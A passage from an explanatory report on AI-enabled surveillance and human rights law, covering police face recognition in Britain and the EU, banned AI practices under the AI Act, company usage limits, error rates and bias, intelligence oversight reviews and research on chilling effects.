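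The rulings also apply poorly to the newest use, face recognition on officers' mobile devices. On 27 November 2026, Privacy International (2026) drew attention to a six-month trial in which the Met is giving 100 officers this technology to identify people on the spot. An officer points the device at one person, so it does not scan a crowd. But the policy that the High Court approved governs cameras that look for people on a watchlist in a permitted place. With a handheld device, the officer chooses both the person and the place, the two choices that the Court of Appeal said the police could not leave to individual officers. The Met will need clear published rules on when an officer may scan someone, which database the device searches and whether the person may refuse.

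## Laws and company rules that ban named uses

In most of the face recognition cases, the courts asked for better rules rather than banning the technology. Legislators and companies have sometimes gone further and banned particular uses of AI by name. These bans are good evidence of what governments and firms accept they must not do, and the exceptions usually show which uses governments wanted to keep.

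### The EU's list of banned practices

The most detailed list of banned uses is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) sets out the article's eight original bans. Two concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The other six concern surveillance, and all six have limits.

| Use | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves out |
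|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification | Police use in public places | Three exceptions for serious cases |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Help in assessing a person whom objective facts already link to a crime |
| Face scraping | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV for a recognition database | Collecting images of particular people |
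| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and all other settings |
| Sorting by sensitive traits | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering biometric data that the user obtained lawfully |
| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on behaviour or traits, if this leads to harm in an unrelated context or harm out of proportion to what they did | Scoring for a related purpose, such as a loan decision based on past repayments |

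The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based "solely" on a person's profile. A police force may not use software that rates a man as a likely burglar from just his age, address and debts. If officers already have facts linking him to a burglary, they may use software to help assess his involvement. It is less clear whether a force could avoid the ban by adding one weak fact, such as an old tip-off, to the profile. The ban generally doesn't cover predictions about places, so it would not stop a force from scoring areas for crime, as the Metropolitan Police does.

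EU law protects employees and students from emotion recognition, but not suspects or travellers. The UN human rights office objects that such software has no solid scientific basis, and that objection applies equally to police interviews and offices. EU law classes most of these other uses as "high-risk", which permits a system but requires testing, documentation and human oversight.

The ban on social scoring might have covered SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, because SyRI used data about education and health insurance. Publishing the risk model would have largely met the Hague court's objection that nobody could check it, but it would not have made SyRI lawful if the ban applied.

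### When EU police may scan faces live

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police may use live biometric identification in public only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack
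- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes Annex II as a list of serious crimes, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The list omits ordinary theft and failing to give notice of a demonstration, the offence for which Russia tracked down Nikolay Glukhin.

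The police can use the technology under these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Each country can allow all three purposes, some of them or none.

Suppose a country has passed such a law, and its police believe a kidnapper is about to take a girl through a railway station. Before they switch on the cameras, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and enter the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then approve this search based on objective evidence. The approval must limit the search to a set time and place and to specific people, here the girl and perhaps her kidnapper. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete all the data and results. They must also report each use to two regulators, and they may not rely solely on a match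 to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on anyone.

The Metropolitan Police's policy would not comply with these rules. A senior officer approves each deployment without going to a judge, and the watchlist can hold more than 10,000 names, including people suspected of offences not listed in Annex II.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on live identification with no exceptions. Governments insisted on exceptions, so the final text is a fair guide to how far they were willing to bind their own police. Statewatch, a London group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, thinks the text does not go nearly far enough. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned Britain against copying the Act, whose safeguards it called "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

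### Stored images

Article 5 does not ban retrospective facial recognition, which the Act treats as a high-risk use subject to conditions. Police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of a crime or a missing person.

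The approval requirement does not apply when police first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The Vienna police could argue that this exception covers their search for the man at the climate protest, because they had a photograph and suspected him of resisting state authority. The AI Act might therefore have helped him less than the data protection law under which he won.

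These conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for such high-risk systems. The same agreement added a ban on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but did not change the six surveillance bans.

### Gaps in scope and enforcement

The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs it. So none of its eight bans stops an intelligence agency from scoring everyone's messages for signs of terrorism. If the police later use the same software against ordinary crime, the Act applies.

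The EU bans have two smaller gaps. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the bans on police use of live identification, biometric sorting and individual risk assessment rest on the EU treaty's data protection article. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU police cooperation, so these three bans do not fully bind them. The ban on live identification also covers only its use, so a European company may still build such a system and sell it to a police force abroad.

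The European Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, but only courts can give a binding interpretation. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains the guidelines in detail. Since August 2025 regulators have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 so far. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under older law in 2024, which is the best-known penalty for face scraping.

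### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights throughout their lifecycle, protect privacy and equality, assess risks, and give people a way to challenge serious harm.

The convention requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that they need a moratorium or a ban, but it bans no use by name and leaves the decision to that party. For private companies, a party can apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

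The convention does not cover national defence. A party can also exempt activities that protect its national security, but only if they still comply with international human rights law. A government that exempts its intelligence agencies therefore accepts in writing that earlier human rights treaties still bind them.

The EU ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, joining Canada, Japan, Israel, Britain and the United States, among others. But the Council of Europe explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its own member states, followed by a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. After Albania signed, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention still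 showed no date of entry into force for the EU, and the convention does not appear to be in force yet. Even if the fifth ratification arrived this week, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

### Britain's planned statute

Britain is outside the EU and has no statute on police face recognition. The government consulted on one between December 2025 and February 2026. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the government then used the King's Speech, which sets out its programme, to promise a legal framework in a Police Reform Bill.

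In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), the UK Home Office proposed a new watchdog that could "in extreme cases" ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. It also promised independent tests for bias, a binding code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses. The statute itself would require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area.

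That last condition would rule out very little, because somebody wanted by the police could be present in any busy town centre. The announcement also did not include approval by a judge, which EU police need for each live search. The planned statute would go further than EU law in one respect, because the government's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says it will cover other public bodies as well as the police.

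William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He supports the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like, and which safeguards Parliament would put in the statute itself. He had also seen that practice differed between police forces. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. A week later the Home Affairs Committee opened a parliamentary inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

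### Face recognition for immigration enforcement

The Home Office has extended live face recognition to immigration. Between November 2025 and February 2026, its Immigration Enforcement branch ran three trials at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland. The branch was looking for people with deportation orders or warrants for immigration crimes. Its policy at the time, the *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, covered only specified ports.

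A new version, dated 8 October 2026, also allows facial recognition for administrative immigration work. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) reports that watchlists could include people who have "failed to comply with immigration conditions of entry or stay", and that cameras could be used at transport hubs and large events. The authorities usually treat overstaying a visa as an administrative matter, though knowingly overstaying can also be a crime. The Home Office told the outlet it was "considering further trials".

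On 25 and 26 November, Immigration Enforcement and Greater Manchester Police used live facial recognition to scan people in Piccadilly Gardens, in central Manchester. Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) calls this the first joint operation of its kind. The group and its allies handed out leaflets on people's rights and intervened when officers stopped someone.

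The Home Office relies on several safeguards. According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), its October policy requires a specific justification and a restricted watchlist, and forbids officers to act on an automated alert alone. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that the policy also sets accuracy thresholds. Under the February procedures in Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR SOP*, the authorising officer had to confirm that no less intrusive means would work. Immigration Enforcement's equality assessment said that the branch deletes non-matches immediately. The Home Office also says that cameras could spare people repeated enforcement visits to homes and workplaces.

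Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the policy "yet another massive expansion" and argued that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches is fundamentally different from looking for criminals. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, is worried about the records behind the watchlists, because the Home Office's digital visa system has already made mistakes. Human review does little to fix this, because an officer may correctly confirm a woman's identity when the database wrongly lists her as an overstayer.

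The legal basis also looks weak. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR Legal Mandate*, from February, relies on "implied powers" in the Immigration Act 1971, which Parliament passed decades before the technology existed. English judges have accepted general police powers combined with a detailed published policy as a legal basis, so the argument could succeed in an English court. But it resembles the one that failed in Vienna, where the police relied on a provision written for fingerprints.

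The Home Office would find necessity even harder to show. Immigration control can be a legitimate aim under the European Convention, but *Glukhin* requires the highest level of justification for live facial recognition. A search for a man whom a court has ordered deported for violence might meet that standard. Scanning a city square for people whose visas have expired probably would not, unless the Home Office could show that milder methods had failed. The department's comparison with home visits is fair for the people it is looking for, but it leaves out the thousands of others whose faces the cameras scan.

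Article 5 of the AI Act might not stop such an operation in the EU, because the ban on live identification applies to law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of crime. Administrative searches would fall under the general ban on processing biometric data in the EU's data protection regulation, which allows exceptions for a substantial public interest.

### What companies accept

Companies are not parties to human rights treaties, so the main standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed these principles unanimously in 2011, but they are not legally binding. Under the principles, every company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and should try to prevent abuses by its customers that are directly linked to its products. It should also investigate these risks in advance and use whatever influence it has over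 a customer who creates them.

The principles also come close to defining "internationally accepted norms". Under them, a company should respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it operates, including at least those in the ICCPR. If national law conflicts with these rights, the company should obey the law but still look for ways to honour them. A promise to serve "any lawful government purpose" therefore falls short of the principles.

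The large AI companies have written some more specific limits into their terms of use.

| Company | Main limits on surveillance | Exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking of people without consent, facial recognition, predictive policing or inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Selected government agencies may use its models for lawful foreign intelligence |
| OpenAI | No live biometric identification in public for police, social scoring, face databases without consent or crime prediction from profiling alone | Its Pentagon contract bars domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" only |
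| Microsoft | No ongoing surveillance or live tracking of a person without valid consent, and no live face recognition on police officers' mobile cameras anywhere | Its wider ban on face recognition for the police covers only US forces |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | Its Pentagon contract allows any lawful government purpose |

A company can change its terms of use at any time, and outsiders seldom learn whether it enforces them. Microsoft publicly enforced its terms in 2025, when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

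### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute tested whether a company can hold a government to its terms. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to almost everything but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

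Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He supported foreign intelligence work but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He argued that some of this surveillance, such as using AI to analyse records about Americans that the government has bought without a warrant, is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI.

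The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were using "mass surveillance" in different senses. If the term means only what US law forbids, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's clause without giving anything up. If it includes analysing data that the government has bought legally, the clause would have banned something the department was otherwise free to do. The Pentagon still had a reasonable point that voters do not choose the executives of AI companies. Anthropic could answer that any supplier may decide what it sells, and that the government can buy elsewhere.

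President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on US systems. Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation". Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, explains that the retaliation was against constitutionally protected speech. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, notes that the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and stop using its model.

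In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) had prematurely declared that Anthropic had won. The rulings could differ because the Pentagon had used two procurement statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the appeals court.

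Neither court had to decide whether the surveillance itself would be lawful. The dispute shows that a company can refuse to take part if it is willing to face the consequences, but other suppliers accepted broader terms within weeks.

### Rules that protect only a country's own people

Anthropic's condition and OpenAI's contract both concern domestic surveillance, but human rights law protects more people than they do. In US surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is mainly a citizen or permanent resident. A student in Chicago on a visa is neither, nor is an undocumented migrant. The ICCPR protects both, even on the narrow reading the United States prefers, because they are within US territory and subject to US jurisdiction. A contract that protects only US persons and nationals therefore falls short of what the United States itself says the treaty requires.

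Anthropic's phrase, "mass domestic surveillance", is better in this respect because it can cover everyone in the country. It still leaves out people abroad. The Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights think a state can owe duties to them, but the United States disagrees.

Domestic surveillance is arguably a special danger because a government can arrest its own residents and use what it learns about them to stay in power. That is a good reason for an extra rule at home, but it does not justify having no rule to protect a German in Berlin whose email the NSA collects. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should respect rights wherever it operates, so a firm that follows them would need some limit on foreign surveillance too.

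### How much the bans prove

The EU and several large companies now reject much the same uses of AI: social scoring, crime prediction from a profile alone, sorting people by sensitive traits, and open-ended live identification by the police. OpenAI's list follows Article 5 of the EU AI Act almost entry by entry, probably because the company sells in the EU and has to comply anyway, so the two lists together are little stronger as evidence than one alone.

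In 2021, 193 states, including China and Russia, adopted a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation is not legally binding and defines neither term, but it means that very few governments openly defend social scoring. Written evidence of a norm against emotion recognition and crime prediction still comes mostly from Europe.

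The security exemptions put the agencies with the greatest capacity for surveillance outside these bans. The agency in the earlier example, which uses a model to read ten million messages a day, would break none of them. The AI Act does not apply to it, its government can exempt it from the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a supplier may permit foreign intelligence work. But these exemptions do not release the agency from human rights law, which the AI convention expressly keeps in place. The ICCPR, the European Convention on Human Rights, and the courts and committees that interpret them still limit intelligence work.

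## How well deployed systems work: hit rates and errors

Necessity depends on whether a system helps achieve its aim, and proportionality depends partly on how many people it wrongly flags. The best public figures on both points concern face recognition. For systems used by intelligence agencies, the public mostly has to rely on a few reviewers who have read the secret files.

### Precision when targets are rare

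Precision is the share of flagged people who are in fact targets. It depends on the number of people the system scans (N), the number of targets among them (T), the detection rate (d), which is the share of targets that the system flags, and the false positive rate (f), which is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags:

precision = dT ÷ (dT + f(N − T))

Suppose a state scores all 60 million of its residents to find 600 people who are planning attacks. Its software flags 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other residents. It finds 594 of the 600, but it also flags about 60,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are planning attacks, is therefore about 1 per cent, even though it classifies about 99.9 per cent of the population correctly.

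| False positive rate | Targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 594 | About 60,000 | About 1 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 594 | About 600 | About 50 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 594 | About 60 | About 91 per cent |

Critics of mass surveillance have often relied on results like the one in the first row, which are a good argument against inaccurate software. At one error in a million, the police could investigate everyone on the list within weeks, and most of those people would be real targets. But the state would still have examined 60 million people to find 600. Better AI weakens the objection to errors but not the objection to intrusion, so anyone who mainly objects to the intrusion should not base their case on false positives.

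The last row is less reassuring if the state repeats the search. If the software scores everyone daily and makes new mistakes each time, 60 false flags a day add up to almost 22,000 a year, while the number of targets stays at 600.

A false alarm rate below one in a million is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident of it, a tester needs about three million innocent cases without an error. This is feasible for face recognition, because an officer can ask for a name and find out whether the software was right. Nobody can check in the same way whether a stranger intends to commit an attack. There are few known attackers to test the software on, and a man who never attacks anyone may have been harmless or may have changed his mind. Low error rates for face recognition are therefore poor evidence about software that scores people for risk.

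### London's cameras in 2026

London's police publish a line of data for every use of live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 6 January to 16 October, and its rows add up to roughly these totals:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 295 |
| Faces scanned (the force's estimate) | 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,878 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 |
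| Arrests | 1,496 |

The cameras produced about one confirmed false alert for every 273,000 faces, using watchlists that mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 names. The force counts about 50 unconfirmed alerts as true. Even if all of those were wrong, almost 98 per cent of the software's alerts would have been correct.

The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force usually divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned instead. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that this rate was 0.0003 per cent for the year to September 2025. It measures the risk to a passer-by, while an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false.

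A true alert means only that the software recognised someone on the watchlist. In 2026 about 52 per cent of alerts led to an arrest. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025, or about 46 per cent. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objects that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The lists also include certain supervised offenders. Checking on them can be a legitimate aim, but it is a weaker reason to scan a crowd than finding a rapist.

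The recorded mistakes have mostly had mild consequences. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson for much longer in February 2024, before that period.

The record omits wanted people whom the cameras missed, because nobody knows who they were. Estimating the detection rate therefore requires a staged test. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran one for the police and reported in 2023. Volunteers walked past the cameras, and the software recognised about 89 per cent of those on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.6. The Met now uses 0.64, so its cameras probably miss slightly more people.

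### Whether the cameras are necessary

A facial recognition system can be very accurate and still achieve almost nothing. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a London rail trial that cost £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. On those results, the force would struggle to show that the scanning helped.

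The Met has a much better case, with about five arrests per deployment. But it scanned around 3,100 faces for each arrest, and the totals do not show how many of the people arrested it could have caught in other ways. To find out, the force could send the same number of officers to wanted people's last known addresses for the same number of hours, and count the arrests. It could also choose at random which of several similar high streets get cameras. Police forces rarely publish such comparisons, although they are needed to judge whether the surveillance is necessary.

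The Met's pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon measured crime as well as arrests. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* reports 170 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Met credits the technology with a 10.5 per cent fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. However, specialist and neighbourhood officers were present at every deployment, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Extra officers can reduce crime without cameras, and crime may have been falling anyway or may have moved a few streets away. A similar town centre with extra officers but no cameras would have made a useful comparison.

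### Errors by ethnicity

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In its 2023 tests of the Metropolitan Police's live system, NPL found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites these tests as evidence that the system is balanced at the settings the force uses.

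By the Met's own figures, eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The BBC reports that the force called the sample very small and any imbalance "not statistically significant". Ten cases are few, but if 40 per cent of the passers-by had been Black and errors had fallen at random, eight or more of the ten would have been Black only about once in 80 times. A mistaken stop does the same harm whatever caused the imbalance, but the imbalance does not prove that the software is biased. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, even a neutral system may confuse more Black passers-by with someone on it.

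NPL found much larger differences in the retrospective system that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* identifies Cognitec as the algorithm's supplier. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people (almost 10 per cent for Black women) at one of the lower settings NPL tested. At that setting, a Black person who was not in the database was well over 100 times as likely as a white person to produce a wrong match.

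In December 2025 the Home Office admitted that facial recognition technology had a problem with black and Asian subjects, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). Police already knew about the bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce it, then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, and its deputy commissioner called the delay "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

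The choice of threshold affects who is harmed by mistakes, and here the police chose one that produced more leads to the detriment of Black and Asian people. A force that knows of a less harmful setting has to justify rejecting it. Wanting more suspects in general is a weak justification, even though some of the extra matches were presumably correct and an officer still had to examine each one.

The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes NPL's tests of an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a planned national service. The worst of these differences may therefore disappear. The argument about searching millions of custody photographs would then depend less on bias and more on whose photographs the police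 should keep.

### Air passengers

Software that screens airline bookings has performed much worse than London's cameras. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU Court of Justice cited figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that human review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks to be wrong matches, so precision before review was at most about 17 per cent.

According to a 2020 European Commission evaluation, the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers for review, and staff referred 0.11 per cent of passengers to the police or another authority. On a plane carrying 200 people, that is about one flagged passenger per flight and one referral every four or five flights. Bookings often contain a name without a verified date of birth, so two people with the same name are easily confused.

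Even a referral is not a proven success, because it means only that an official thought the match worth pursuing, and the passenger may have done nothing wrong. The figures do give a practical reason for the court's insistence on human review, since without it the authorities would have acted mostly on mistakes. The figures also predate recent advances in AI, and better name matching could remove many of the errors, but the screening would be just as intrusive.

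### Four reviews of bulk and large-scale surveillance

Intelligence agencies publish almost nothing comparable to the Met's table. The most useful evidence comes from David Anderson in Britain and the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read secret files.

In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records, which covered nearly every call in the country but not its content. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Officials had credited the records with helping in 12 cases, but the board concluded that they had mostly provided information the FBI already had or could have obtained with a targeted request. In one case the records had arguably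 helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, though the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A majority of the board recommended ending the programme, and Congress ended it in 2015.

A narrower replacement, under which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested them, did little better. Over four years, it cost about $100 million and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

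By contrast, all the board's members agreed in July 2014 that the surveillance programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was valuable. Section 702 let the agencies obtain the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. The board reviewed more than 50 counter-terrorism cases. In about 30 of them, the programme first revealed an unknown operative or plot, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation.

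In 2023 the board again found Section 702 valuable, but it split over the FBI's searches of the collected messages for information about Americans. The FBI ran almost five million such searches between 2019 and 2022. A majority of three thought the government had shown little benefit from them and wanted a court to approve each one. Two members disagreed, warning that this would slow down urgent investigations. The majority was right to assess the searches separately from the collection, because a programme can be valuable without every part of it being necessary.

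David Anderson's British review (2016) was the most favourable to bulk powers. He and a small expert team examined about 60 case studies and questioned agency staff. He found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk collection of communications data and bulk personal datasets, and a distinct but unproven case for bulk hacking. Bulk interception contributed to almost half of GCHQ's intelligence reports. He thought the alternatives would often be slower, more dangerous, more expensive or more intrusive.

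The verdicts differ partly because the programmes collected different kinds of information from different places. The telephone programme gathered domestic records that the FBI could usually get by asking a phone company about a single number. Section 702 collects the content of messages from chosen foreign targets, which is harder to get any other way. British bulk interception reaches foreign networks where no company would answer a British request.

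The reviewers also used different standards. The US board asked what would have happened without the telephone records, which is close to the legal test of necessity. Anderson asked whether the powers were useful and whether alternatives could match them. His terms of reference did not cover proportionality, so a court could accept all his findings and still rule that the harm outweighed the benefit. His figure for GCHQ's reports also measures use more than need, since an agency with a large store of data will naturally draw on it.

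All four reviews started from files and cases that the agencies supplied, and agencies have a reason to choose successes. The reviewers could ask for more, so their conclusions are far better evidence than a press release. The taxi driver's case still gives reason to be cautious about official claims, because a federal appeals court found in 2020 that public statements about the role of telephone records in catching him did not match the classified record.

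### Section 702 in late 2026

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The intelligence court reportedly gave its approval for one year in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, surveillance under FISA would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so most of the collection could not continue under that requirement.

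Sledge reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

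The US government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Like Anderson's figure for GCHQ, this shows that the agencies use the material heavily, but not what they could have learned by other means.

The FBI's own statistics are closer to a test of necessity. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. If the FBI could give up more than nine in ten of its searches without missing serious threats, most of the earlier ones were unnecessary. The FBI's defenders could answer that agents have become too cautious and lost leads. Nobody outside the government can tell from a count of searches which is right, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) found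 that supporters and critics of the law disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

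## Experiments and surveys on whether surveillance deters lawful behaviour

Error rates mostly concern the people a system flags, but surveillance can also deter people it never flags from lawful behaviour. Researchers have found this chilling effect in web traffic, experiments and interviews. It seems small in most experiments on ordinary internet users, but activists whom a government has already threatened describe severe effects.

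### Where deterrence enters the test

Deterrence matters mainly to proportionality, because it adds to the harm a measure does. A camera that deletes the image of a passer-by's face within a second does little to her privacy, but if it keeps her away from a demonstration, it also limits her freedom of assembly, and the other demonstrators lose a supporter. The English judges in *Bridges* held that negligible effects on many individuals do not add up to a serious one. That reasoning works badly for deterrence, because a march is much weaker if half the intended participants stay at home, however minor each person's reason.

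Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* that courts give too little weight to the way surveillance deters lawful behaviour. Agencies can describe successful operations, and judges often accept their accounts because the details are secret. It is much harder to show a court what people decided not to say. The European Court of Human Rights often warns that secret surveillance may destroy democracy in the name of defending it, but Murray and colleagues argue that the court pays very little attention to the effect on society as a whole.

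### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

The best-known study of real behaviour, Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), compared traffic to English Wikipedia before and after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. Penney chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government list for monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". He collected their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. He also had 415 people recruited online rate how sensitive each topic was.

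Views of the Wikipedia articles fell suddenly by about 30 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the Toronto research group where Penney was a fellow, adds that traffic fell further for the topics that raters considered especially sensitive. This supports his explanation, since a general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not affect those topics more than others.

The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's careful method but noted that it counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could explain a downward trend but is unlikely to explain a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 is a more serious problem, because it had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and a return to normal would make the drop look larger.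 The trend lines are also based on only 32 monthly totals, so the 81 million views are weaker evidence than the number suggests.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier studied Google searches in 41 countries, comparing sensitive and embarrassing terms with neutral ones. They found that searches for sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent, according to The Signpost. Both studies found a fall, but the sizes differed widely.

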